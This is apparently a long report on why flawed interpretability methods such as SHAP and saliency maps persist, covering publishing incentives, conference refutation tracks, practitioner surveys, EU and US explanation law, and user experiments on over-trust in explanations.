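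*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) reports an independent test of the simulation, in which a programmer rebuilt it from the written description without looking at the original code. Most of the results held up, but the comparison exposed a coding error that made every lab replicate studies at the original rate, whatever rate it had inherited. With the error fixed, the labs' replication rate rose to nearly 100% of studies after about 730,000 steps and then declined.

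Under the model's formulas, a study of a new hypothesis at an effort of 75 leads to a paper only 12.5% of the time, so it earns 0.125 points on average, while a replication earns a guaranteed 0.5 (leaving aside the penalties). At the lowest effort, a new hypothesis earns 0.68 and is the better choice. Labs in the corrected simulation therefore replicated other people's work when that earned more points, but they did it carelessly, and the false-positive rate still rose to 0.67. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) say in a correction to the original paper that their conclusions stand.

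### The same arithmetic for interpretability methods

Suppose researchers propose 1,000 interpretability methods, of which 100 are sound, and publish each method that passes some test. Sound methods pass 80% of the time, so 80 of them get through. If unsound methods pass 5% of the time, 45 of the other 900 also get through, and the share of published methods that are sound is

80 / (80 + 45) = 64%.

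If unsound methods pass 50% of the time, 450 get through, and the share falls to

80 / (80 + 450) ≈ 15%.

Nobody knows the real figures for interpretability, but a pass rate of 50% is quite possible when researchers judge explanations by eye, as many do in genomics.

McElreath and Smaldino (2015), in *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, found that the rate of false positives and the share of true hypotheses matter most for reliability. In the example with the lax test, doubling the number of sound proposals to 200 would raise the share of published methods that are sound from 15% to about 29%. A strict test would raise it to 64% without any better ideas. They also point out that whatever makes first results unreliable makes replications unreliable too. If the methods that passed the lax test had to pass a second, equally lax one, only 22% of the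 survivors would be sound, compared with 74% after a strict second test. (Both figures assume that the results of the two tests are independent.)

In the simulation, more careful labs publish fewer papers because care takes time and removes false positives that they could have published. The extra time is a good explanation for the shortage of user studies, which require volunteers and sometimes doctors, but not for skipping a comparison with a randomised network, which takes little compute. A team that has spent months on a new saliency method still has a reason to avoid this comparison, because it may have nothing to publish if the maps barely change.

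The outcome of such simulations depends on what the labs can do. In *The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020), labs can put effort into theory, which helps them choose hypotheses that are more likely to be true. Good science can then survive the pressure to publish. In interpretability, the closest equivalent might be working out what an explanation must do before designing a method to produce it. Few authors seem to do this, since few papers in Moshkovitz and colleagues' audit contained a formal definition, although a missing definition is only a rough sign of missing theory.

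Smaldino and McElreath believe their model's result holds if negative results are harder to publish or if carelessness increases output, but they did not run a full sensitivity analysis. They also note that publication volume rarely decides a career on its own, and that hiring committees in some fields look at quality.

Their evidence from real science concerns statistical power, the probability that a study detects an effect that exists. The psychologist Jacob Cohen warned in 1962 that most psychology studies had too little power. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of the social and behavioural sciences covering 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect a small effect was 0.24, so a typical study would miss such an effect about three times out of four. They found no sign of improvement over the period.

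This closely parallels the persistence of interpretability methods, because the flaw and its remedy, larger samples, were both well known. But it doesn't show that incentives were the cause. Surveys have found that many psychologists misunderstand statistical power, which suggests that ignorance was the cause. Smaldino and McElreath reply that the common misunderstandings all seem to make positive results more likely, while misunderstandings that hurt careers are rare. If they are right, incentives can influence which mistakes remain common, so incentives could still be the underlying cause even when a SHAP user is unaware of the method's flaws.

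### What researchers in machine learning report

Lipton applied the complaint to interpretability in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017). He wrote that academic incentives discourage researchers from asking what interpretability is for, since careers depend on technical work. He said conferences would publish an algorithm that someone claimed was interpretable, but not a paper on the foundations of such claims. He gave no data, and part of the complaint is now out of date. One reason he gave was that technical conferences rarely published position papers, which argue for a view instead of presenting a technical result, but NeurIPS now has a track for them.

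*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective by a team at Oregon State University, describes similar pressure against user studies. The team compares its field with drug development, where many drugs succeed in small early trials but fail in large ones, and researchers publish all of these trials. In computer science, the team says, the publishing culture discourages large user studies of existing methods, especially those with disappointing results, because they contain no new method. The retrospective also reports that the team's own explanations did not help volunteers tell four types of breast cancer cell apart, because after a little practice the volunteers did almost as well as the network anyway.

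Orgad and colleagues argue that novelty is enough for acceptance and that applied work earns too little credit. They also report on reviews from a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, meaning work that helps someone make a decision or improve a model. For 21.8% of the submissions, at least one reviewer called the work insufficiently actionable. Some reviewers therefore do object to a lack of practical use when the venue asks for useful work. But the figure is weak evidence about ordinary conferences, and it doesn't show whether the objection affected acceptance.

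NeurIPS's written rules give more credit for evaluating existing methods than these complaints suggest. Its 2026 reviewing guidelines state that originality "does not necessarily require introducing an entirely new method" and that new insights from evaluating existing methods are equally valuable. But reviewers may not follow the guidelines, and authors may not expect them to. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' audit, 77% of the papers had a new method as their main contribution.

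*Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) gives the most detailed account of what happens after a flawed paper appears. Journals can retract or correct papers, but the largest machine learning conferences generally have no editorial board that can remove a paper after acceptance, no way for authors or trusted third parties to attach corrections, and no means of making authors withdraw their work. ICLR lets researchers post public comments on submissions, but Schaeffer and colleagues argue that few people see the comments and that they have little influence.

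As a result, critics often publish elsewhere. The online journal Distill published *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), a response to a prominent paper on why tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier. The response has 2% as many citations as that paper. A paper on a method called Doc2Vec has almost 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible. Readers would have to piece this together from comments on several websites.

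The 2% figure comes from a single pair of papers, which Schaeffer and colleagues chose because it illustrated their point. A critique is usually narrower than the paper it criticises, so it might attract far fewer citations even if it is widely accepted. A fairer comparison would take every critique published in some period, wherever it appeared, and check whether citations of the criticised paper changed afterwards.

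Schaeffer and colleagues say that some of their observations rest on community anecdotes and personal experience, because peer-reviewed evidence about critiques of published work is scarce. Their claim that reviewers are indifferent to critiques depends on these anecdotes, although their description of the missing procedures can be checked against the conferences' rules. They cite one researcher who submitted a critique to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that explicitly invites reproducibility studies, and still had to push back hard against reviewers who didn't see the point. Another researcher found that a new training algorithm had been compared with a badly tuned competitor, but he never wrote this up as a paper because he thought the research community wouldn't value it.

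Smaldino and McElreath cite research finding that many social scientists whose hypotheses failed never submitted the results, so no reviewer saw them. They also note that the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* had until recently refused failed replications of studies it had published. If negative results are lost mostly before submission, a study of reviewers would miss most of the loss, and better reviewing rules would change little until authors trusted them enough to submit.

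Researchers could run a fairly simple controlled test of reviewers. They could write three versions of one paper about a saliency method, identical except that the method passes the weight randomisation test in the first, fails it in the second, and isn't tested in the third, and then assign the versions to reviewers at random. If incentives explain why papers omit such tests, the third version should score about as well as the first and much better than the second. ICLR posts its reviews publicly, so researchers could also compare the scores of real submissions that report such tests with the scores of those that don't. That comparison would be less reliable, because careful authors probably write better papers in other ways too.

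### Whether conferences now reward refutations

By late 2026, NeurIPS had not opened the refutations track that Schaeffer and colleagues wanted. Its *2026 Conference* page lists calls for main-track papers, evaluations and datasets, position papers and reproducibility studies, among others, but none for refutations. The conference did, however, introduce two changes in that direction.

NeurIPS describes its reproducibility track as an experiment. The track welcomes failures to reproduce a result as well as successes. According to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, the journal TMLR must accept a paper before it can enter the track, and the paper belongs to TMLR's proceedings, not those of NeurIPS. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which runs the track, accepted 16 papers for presentation in December 2026. At least four of them concern interpretability. MLRC (2026) lists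 an Outstanding Paper Award for one of the four, a reproduction of work that interprets a type of network directly from its weights. Schaeffer and two colleagues won another for their critique of a technique for generating text. They had originally offered the critique as an example of what a refutation track could publish.

These awards show that critics can earn recognition, but the track is a poor fit for the best-known flaws in interpretability. It only accepts papers about work published since 2025, which excludes the original LIME and SHAP papers, though someone could use it to re-examine a 2025 paper that relies on SHAP. A more basic problem is that many flawed explanations are perfectly reproducible. Anyone who runs guided backpropagation on the same network and photograph will get the same map, and the dispute is over what the map means. Schaeffer and colleagues preferred "refutations"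 to "reproducibility" in their track's name for a similar reason, since a paper can draw wrong conclusions from correct results.

The other change is a "Negative Results" category in the main track. NeurIPS (2026) gives the example of a 2016 paper showing that standard theory could not explain why neural networks work well on new data. The reviewing guidelines for the category require that a result be surprising, contradict a popular belief, concern something people need or want, and rest on deeper analysis than a report that an experiment didn't turn out as hoped.

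The first sanity checks for saliency maps would probably have met this standard. If a team ran the same checks on its own model today and the maps failed, the result would not meet it, because the failure is no longer surprising. But abandoning a flawed method requires many such checks, in hospitals and genomics labs as well as in machine learning departments. The category rewards people for discovering a flaw but offers them little for continuing to check for it once it is known.

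Even a refutation track would need claims specific enough to refute. Schaeffer and colleagues quote the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who complained that a proposed privacy technique called InstaHide came with no definition of "private", so nobody could write a paper claiming to break it. An interpretability paper that offers "insight into the model's reasoning" with no criterion for failure is just as hard to refute. Vague definitions can therefore make the incentive problem worse, because a critic must first establish what the original claim was.

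### Why the same incentives might do more harm in interpretability

Pressure to publish and a preference for novelty exist throughout machine learning, as Orgad and colleagues acknowledge, so these incentives alone can't explain why flawed methods would be a particular problem in interpretability. They argue that other subfields have benchmarks to keep these incentives in check, while interpretability has no agreed standard that would do the same. A new image classifier, for example, has to score well on a standard set of photographs, so a researcher who wants to publish something new also has to produce something that works.

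Benchmarks are less dependable than this answer implies. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, examined ten public leaderboards covering language, vision, audio and other areas. For each pair of leading models, Oh asked whether the one with the higher average met three modest conditions:

- its lead was more than negligible compared with how much the gap varied between tasks;
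- it won on more than 60% of the tasks;
- reversing the ranking would require removing more than a fifth of the tasks.

In more than half of the comparisons, the higher-ranked model failed at least one. Oh adds that researchers have known about such problems for years but still claim the best results on the same thin evidence. Interpretability is therefore not the only field where practices persist after criticism.

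However, these failures are concentrated at the top of the rankings. On one widely used test of language models, Oh found the highest failure rates among the top 10 models, and the rate fell as the comparison expanded to the top 60. Benchmarks are bad at separating the best model from the second best, but better at separating good models from mediocre ones. Exposing a broken method takes only this coarser comparison. An image classifier that did no better than chance would stand out on any leaderboard. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in most of Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, yet they remain in wide use. Oh's findings therefore don't refute Orgad and colleagues' answer, at least for serious failures.

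Standard tests can still take a long time to expose a problem. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a 2021 study of deep reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, often by playing video games. The study re-evaluated more than 16 prominent papers, some six years old, and concluded that many of the new algorithms were not the improvements their inventors had claimed. The field had standard tests throughout that period, but researchers had not analysed the scores carefully enough.

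That critique also won an award, and critics of interpretability methods have done well too. "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" is among the field's most cited papers, the impossibility theorem appeared in one of the best-known scientific journals, and researchers have published negative results on sparse autoencoders. These cases count against the strong claim that nobody gains by exposing a flaw. But they are all critiques that succeeded, and critiques that nobody wrote or accepted would leave little trace. The cases also fit a weaker claim, that researchers get credit for criticizing a famous method but not for routine checks of ordinary papers.

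Incentives to publish can only indirectly affect people who don't publish. Most of the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed used LIME, SHAP and similar methods at companies, even though they had often seen the methods disagree. Academic incentives may have determined which methods were available to them and how much those methods had been tested. But these incentives don't explain why a data scientist at a bank keeps using an explanation after seeing a second method contradict it.

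## What practitioners say, and what laws and customers ask for

A data scientist at a bank may use SHAP because it is easy to install, because her colleagues like the charts, or because the law requires the bank to explain its decisions. A survey and interviews give evidence about the first two reasons. The legal texts show what a company must explain and whether the explanation has to be faithful.

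### How users choose and check a method

Besides auditing conference papers, Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 43 people about a recent project in which they had explained a model. Nine had used only models that are understandable by design, and the other 34 had used post-hoc methods. The table shows why people in each group chose their method. Respondents could give more than one reason.

| Reason | Users of post-hoc methods (34) | Users of understandable models only (9) |
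|---|---|---|
| Easy to implement, or well documented | 18 (52.9%) | 5 (55.6%) |
| Popular | 16 (47.1%) | 4 (44.4%) |
| Backed by rigorous research and testing | 10 (29.4%) | 6 (66.7%) |
| Easy for the end user to work with | 8 (23.5%) | 3 (33.3%) |

Among users of post-hoc methods, ease and popularity both came ahead of research, as social uptake predicts. Users of understandable models cared about ease and popularity about as much, but more of them also cited research. Nine people are too few to conclude much from that difference.

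Even the gap between 18 and 10 could be due to chance. The published figures don't show how many people gave both reasons. If nobody did, and the two reasons were equally common in the wider population, a gap at least this large would still occur nearly one time in five. Popularity can also be a sensible reason to choose a tool, because other users will have found many of the bugs in a popular package and colleagues will already know how to read its charts.

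The sample was also more academic than the word "practitioners" suggests, with 24 of the 34 participants working in academia and only 6 in industry. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part.

More worryingly, 8 of the 34 (23.5%) did not evaluate whether their explanations were correct. Of these, 5 expected them to be correct because they matched expectations, and 3 weren't sure. Among the others, 15 compared their explanations with expert knowledge, 13 ran sanity checks suited to their subject, 12 used a quantitative metric and 4 ran a user study.

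Comparing an explanation with expert knowledge mostly tests whether the explanation is plausible. If a credit officer objects to the top factor in a SHAP chart, the data scientist can't tell from the objection whether the model or the explanation is wrong.

Fifteen respondents (44.1%) said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, which fits two of the five candidate reasons for continued use. Some may never have heard of the published tests, while others may have known several but had no way to choose among them, since the tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. The survey had no question about whether respondents knew of the criticism, so its results can't distinguish these two groups.

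Most respondents were nonetheless satisfied. Fifteen said the method had helped significantly with their goals and 11 said it had helped moderately, together 76.5%. Only one said it had not helped at all. This gives only weak support to the view that continued use is often reasonable, because nobody compared the method with a simple baseline. All nine users of understandable models also reported significant or moderate help.

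How much a good rating means also depends on the goal. Eighteen people wanted to debug or improve a model. A developer who follows a misleading explanation may find out when her fix doesn't work, so her rating reflects some experience of success or failure. Twenty wanted to enhance trust, and for them a convincing but false explanation could count as a complete success. (People could name several goals, and the published results don't link goals to ratings.)

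### Who uses explanations inside a company

A study by Bhatt and colleagues, which Moshkovitz and colleagues cite, gives a fuller picture of companies, although its interviews date from 2020. It drew on conversations with about fifty people at some thirty organisations. Most of the explanations in use there were for the engineers who built the models, to help with debugging, and few reached the people the models affected.

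For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 people from 20 companies, including several who worked on credit decisions at banks. They recruited acquaintances in industry, who then suggested others, so the interviewees were probably more interested in interpretability than most of their peers. From the interviews, they distinguished three roles. Builders develop the model. Breakers, who often know the business better than they know machine learning, look for ways it goes wrong. Consumers use its output.

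Interviewees said that people in these roles negotiate interpretability with one another, and use it to build trust between colleagues as well as in the model. At a lender, for example, the builder might show a SHAP chart to a senior credit officer, who would recognise some of the factors and question one or two. The builder would then change the model, and both would trust it and each other more.

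Such a meeting can be useful even if the chart is partly wrong, because the credit officer can say what she knows. But it also gives the builder a reason to keep a method that produces familiar charts, even though a successful meeting isn't evidence that the chart was faithful. A more faithful method might be less useful to the builder at first if its results were harder to read or made the model look strange.

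The 2026 survey suggests that the audience for explanations is still mainly professional. Of the 34 users of post-hoc methods, 21 intended their explanations for machine learning researchers and practitioners, 17 for experts in other fields, and 10 for people with no special knowledge. Most of this audience could in principle have run a faithfulness test or asked a colleague to run one, which a refused applicant cannot do. Fifteen of the 34 users found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users.

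### What the software does by default

Only 4 of the 34 had trouble finding an easy, ready-made implementation, while 15 did not know how to check quality. This is probably the survey's most useful finding about software, because it suggests that current tools make it easy to produce an explanation but give much less help with testing it.

Cloud services reduce the effort further. Amazon and Google have built scores based on Shapley values into their services for training and running models. A bank that already uses such a service can get a chart of these scores with a few lines of configuration, but its staff would have to design their own test to compare the chart with reruns of the model.

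Users can also take a side in a technical dispute without noticing, by accepting a software default. The documentation for the SHAP package describes two ways to explain models built from decision trees. As of 2025, if a user supplied a sample of reference data, the package computed the marginal version of SHAP by default, and the documentation cited Janzing and colleagues' argument for it. Without reference data, the package filled in missing facts using the share of training examples that followed each branch of the trees.

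The two calculations can give the same applicant different scores. Someone who leaves out the reference data, perhaps only because the code runs without it, therefore changes what the chart measures. The package's maintainers learned of the criticism and documented the choice, but a user can still make that choice without reading about it. Nine of the 34 respondents said it was unclear how to set their method's parameters.

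More technical papers would do little to change this. A package that required users to choose between the two versions before drawing a chart, or that printed the results of a few reruns beside each score, would reach people who never read conference papers.

### European data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in 2025.

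A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating firm, found that she was not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that showed her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the firm had not told her enough. The ruling became final, but the firm provided nothing further. The City of Vienna, responsible for enforcement, declined to act because it considered that the firm had met its duty.

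The woman challenged that refusal before a court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to determine what the firm had to disclose. The expert's list included the mathematical formula and the value the firm had assigned to her for each factor. It also included other scores the firm had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the formula and values. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice whether a person must be able to find out if the decision was really based on the information provided. It reasoned that otherwise any company could give false information and the right would be useless.

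The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough. If the firm believed the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the protected information to the regulator or the court, which would decide how much she could see.

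The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. A plausible list of reasons that did not match the calculation would not be enough, even if it satisfied the recipient. But the Court of Justice set no test for whether an explanation is faithful. It answered the question about checking together with two others, and did not say in its answer that people must be able to verify the explanation themselves.

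The judgment's one practical suggestion is that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the firm to tell the woman how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. For neural networks, SHAP scores can't reliably answer this kind of question, according to the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues. A company can answer it by changing the data and running the model again. European law therefore gives companies no reason to prefer SHAP for this purpose, and a company that used SHAP scores to predict the effect of a change would be taking both a legal and a scientific risk.

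According to Kowalski's *AI Act* (2026), a proposal to amend the GDPR was still before the European Parliament in August 2026, and further negotiations were likely.

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The GDPR right covers only decisions made solely by automated means, so it doesn't apply when a loan officer makes the final decision after looking at a model's score. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers many of these cases. It lets people demand an explanation when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects them and that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights (European Commission, *Article 86*). High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026).

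The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover both the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The article contains no equivalent of the Court's phrase "actually applied", and it doesn't specify whether the main elements include the factors behind the model's score. A lender might argue that it has complied by telling the applicant that an officer refused the loan because the risk score was above the cut-off, an explanation that would require no interpretability method.

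The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), which represents more than 40 consumer groups, wants a stricter reading of Article 86. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), it argues that the Court's interpretation of "meaningful" should also apply to that article, since both laws use the word and serve similar purposes. It asks for official guidelines requiring explanations detailed enough for people to recognise a breach of the law and complain about it. Without guidelines, it warns, the right could become "a purely formal obligation". Its recommendations cover what an explanation should contain and when companies should give it, but include no procedure for testing whether the explanation matches the model.

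It is unclear whether people can use the right yet. An Austrian government manual, the Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), gave 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In July 2026, however, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, moving those that define and regulate systems such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027. It did not amend Article 86, which is in a different chapter. According to A&amp;O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), provisions that the EU had not postponed began to apply on 2 August 2026.

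The right to an explanation has therefore existed since August on one reading, but on another it has no practical effect until the rules that define a high-risk system apply. The Act also exempts systems in use before those rules start, unless their design later changes significantly, and the amending law moves this cut-off to the new, later date. (Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030.) A bank that put its credit model into service in 2026 and did not change its design could therefore argue that it owes no explanations under the Act even after December 2027.

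Article 86 can't explain why companies adopted SHAP in earlier years, except where they were preparing for it. It could matter more in future, because companies will have to decide what to send to people who ask for an explanation. Without guidelines, many may send whatever their existing software produces.

### US credit law

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since long before SHAP existed. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, sets the rules. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, the reasons must be specific and include the principal ones, and a lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official interpretation adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored.

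This is also a faithfulness requirement, but lenders can meet it with little detail. A lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an application", so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The shorter wording leaves out whether a longer residence would help, so if an attribution method gets that wrong, the applicant will never see the mistake.

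The regulation also provides sample forms with a checklist of common reasons. According to a copy of the rules that the legal database CustomsMobile had checked in August 2026, proper use of the forms still satisfies the duty to give reasons. Lenders therefore need a way to turn a model's decision into a few ticks on a list of factors, and ranking features by SHAP score can easily serve as one.

SHAP also fits the way lenders chose reasons before they had neural networks. The official interpretation by the CFPB, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, requires no particular method, but it describes two acceptable ones for credit scoring systems. In one of them, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of all applicants, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. If the model is a simple weighted sum, the marginal SHAP score of factor i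 is

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ),

where wᵢ is the factor's weight, xᵢ is the applicant's value and x̄ᵢ is the average value. This is the same comparison. The other method uses applicants who only just passed instead of all applicants, and SHAP can reproduce that as well if the lender changes the reference data.

For these simple models, SHAP is a sound way to meet the duty. Problems arise when the lender replaces the weighted sum with a neural network, because a factor's effect then depends on the applicant's other details and is no longer a fixed number of points. SHAP still produces one number per factor, and the notices look the same, but there is no longer a single correct answer for those numbers to match. As the example of the refused applicant showed, SHAP and LIME can select different principal reasons from the same model, and both can name only factors that the model used.

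The conditional version of SHAP carries a clearer legal risk because it can give a high score to a factor the model ignores. A refusal notice that listed this factor would give a reason the lender never considered, which the official interpretation doesn't allow. The flaw that matters most for a refusal notice is therefore different from the one that matters for advice on improving an application.

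US regulators did once address these methods directly, in the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which covered credit decisions based on complex algorithms. A footnote noted that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders who relied on them still had to be able to validate the approximation. This requirement was much closer to a working standard of faithfulness than anything in the regulation, although the circular specified no test.

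The circular no longer has official standing because the CFPB withdrew it on 12 May 2025, as the bureau's *Withdrawn Guidance* records. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists it alongside a later circular on the proper use of the sample forms. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) observes that the bureau didn't dispute the content of any of the documents in its withdrawal notice, and that its main reason was a general policy against issuing guidance. Lenders still have to give accurate reasons, but the bureau no longer publishes a warning that post-hoc methods might fail to provide them.

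Limited evidence suggests that lenders use SHAP for their notices. Researchers at Wells Fargo have published a version designed for this purpose, and the bureau has warned lenders about post-hoc methods in general. Neither fact shows how many lenders use these methods in their notices, or whether they validate them first.

### Why so few respondents mentioned the law

Only 3 of the 34 users of post-hoc methods in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey (8.8%) named compliance with regulations as a goal. This is weak evidence that legal duties have little to do with the use of these methods, because with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 24%.

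The mix of respondents is a bigger problem, because academics seldom have to send refusal notices. The published results don't show where the three people who named compliance worked, so anywhere from none to all three could be among the six from industry. A survey of banks and insurers might produce a very different figure.

Legal pressure could also matter even if data scientists don't mention it when asked why they use a tool. A bank's legal department might decide that every credit model needs a tool that generates reasons, and the bank might then buy one that uses SHAP. A data scientist on the fraud team could later use the same tool to debug a model. If someone asked why she chose it, she would truthfully say that it was easy to use and that everyone at the bank used it, without mentioning the legal pressure that led the bank to buy it.

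But the law explains why lenders give explanations better than it explains why they choose a flawed method. None of these laws requires SHAP, and a lender could comply by using a simple model whose reasons anyone can read off. Both the Court of Justice and the US rule require reasons that match the decision, so a lender that took the wording seriously would have a motive to test its method. That motive is weak because the laws prescribe no test and the person who receives the explanation usually can't see the model. In the Austrian case, the contradiction came to light because the firm had disclosed a favourable score to someone it had rated as a bad risk, but most unfaithful explanations would contain no such obvious clue.

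Researchers could separate the law's influence on the use of SHAP from that of convenience by comparing models within the same bank. The law requires banks to give reasons for credit decisions, but usually not for choosing which customers receive an advertisement. If the law drives the use of SHAP, the bank should use it much more often for credit models and should have adopted it there first. If teams use it equally often for both and adopted it at about the same time, convenient software and the influence of colleagues are more likely causes.

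## Experiments on people who use explanations

People who use a tool every day usually learn its faults, but daily use doesn't expose errors in explanations of a model's predictions. A loan officer who relies on a model's predictions of default will eventually learn how many approved borrowers stopped paying. But suppose the SHAP chart that came with a prediction puts missed payments at the top when the network relied on the applicant's postcode. Nothing that happens later will reveal the mistake, so the officer will take a plausible explanation for a correct one.

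She can compare each chart with what she would expect, but this is a weak test. Suppose a sound method produces a plausible chart 90% of the time and an unsound one 80% of the time. If the officer starts out undecided, one plausible chart should raise her confidence that the method is sound from 50% to only

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%.

If she instead counts every plausible chart as a success, the unsound method will seem to succeed four times out of five.

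Few papers on interpretability include user studies, but there are enough to test parts of this account.

### Data scientists and planted errors

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020), researchers watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company look for problems in a model and its data. The model used 1994 US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five participants had SHAP charts. The other six had a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so its charts show exactly how it reaches a prediction. Everyone received a printed tutorial.

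The researchers had interviewed six other data scientists about common problems in their work and built six of these into the exercise.

| Problem | Participants who noticed it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| The data may be too old for use today | 10 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Someone filled in missing ages with the average, 38 | 4 |
| Two features contain the same information about education | 3 |
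| The categories for weekly working hours are arbitrary | 3 |
| Federal employees appear under three different names | 1 |

Kaur and colleagues counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing a problem, but participants still noticed only about 2.5 of the six problems on average. Even that average overstates how much the tools helped, because the questions more or less pointed to the two problems that most people noticed. One question, for example, asked whether the 1994 model would work well on current data. The other four problems were in the data, and participants noticed them in 11 out of 44 chances, or 25%.

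The researchers had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which caused a clearly visible spike in the predictions at that age. One participant saw the spike and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0.

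Some participants trusted the tool because other people used it. "I guess this is a publicly available tool... must be doing something right," said one SHAP user. Another said they didn't fully understand SHAP values, but noted that the tool was popular and assumed it showed them for a reason. Practitioners in the 2026 survey also named popularity as a reason for choosing a method, but these participants relied on it instead of understanding the results. By contrast, one SHAP user who couldn't work out how to read the scores wanted to go back and check every earlier answer.

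These sessions show that people can explain away an oddity they can plainly see, which makes it less likely that they would notice a subtler fault in the method. The sessions don't show people being misled by a flawed method, because the charts correctly displayed what the models had learned.

The same team then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning, using the same data and models. For about half (97), the researchers rearranged the feature names on the charts so that the least important features appeared most important and vice versa. The false charts detectably changed only one of the eight outcomes the team compared. Participants who saw them were less confident that the model was reasonable.

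The false charts had no detectable effect on participants' confidence in their own understanding, their confidence that the explanations were reasonable, the mental effort they reported, or their rating of whether the model was ready for use. The false charts also didn't make participants more likely to voice suspicions about the data, the model or the tool. Accuracy at reading the charts didn't change either, but there was no reason to expect it to, since people can still find the third-highest bar on a false chart.

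Participants who saw the false charts blamed the model, although the charts were at fault and both groups saw the same model. If people also do this in their daily work, even a plainly wrong explanation may not make them doubt the method that produced it.

In the survey, only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe what the scores on a chart of a single prediction represented, yet about two thirds of participants rated the model as more ready for deployment than not. Participants with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and rated the model as less ready for deployment.

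### Less time and fewer correct answers

The survey had no group without explanations. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) included such a group in an experiment with 119 practitioners, reported in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They preregistered the experiment by recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Participants answered five multiple-choice questions about a model of the same census data, such as which feature they would remove or which change would raise a person's predicted income.

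The control group had the model and a programming notebook but no ready-made explanations. Two groups had static charts, one from a GAM and the other from SHAP. The last two had interactive tools, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard and Google's What-If Tool. The table's percentages for wrong answers come from the published counts.

| Group | People | Average time (minutes) | Correct | Wrong but plausible | Wrong and implausible |
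|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation tool | 25 | 19.7 | 59% | 35% | 6% |
| GAM charts | 24 | 3.9 | 44% | 46% | 10% |
| SHAP charts | 25 | 4.6 | 42% | 38% | 19% |
| Explanation Dashboard | 22 | 3.3 | 41% | 45% | 15% |
| What-If Tool | 23 | 4.6 | 42% | 42% | 17% |

Participants with static charts spent between a fifth and a quarter as long on the questions as the control group. The paper's headline figure is that they were 17% less accurate, meaning that the SHAP group scored 17 percentage points lower than the control group. The control group got about three of the five questions right, and the others got about two. Each question had five possible answers, two of which counted as correct, so guessing would score 40% on average, only slightly below what the groups with tools scored.

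Kaur and colleagues attribute this to bounded rationality, the idea that people decide with limited time, information and attention. Instead of comparing every option, they settle for one that seems good enough, which psychologists call satisficing. This saves effort and often works well, but it fails when that option is wrong. On this account, an analyst who gets an acceptable answer quickly from a clear chart stops looking. Participants in the control group read documentation and wrote their own code far more often than the others.

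The results fit this account better for the GAM than for SHAP. With GAM charts, most of the additional mistakes were plausible answers, as the account predicts. With SHAP charts, the share of plausible mistakes rose only from 35% to 38%, while the share of implausible ones more than tripled. Some SHAP users may therefore have been confused or in a hurry, rather than satisfied with a good-enough answer.

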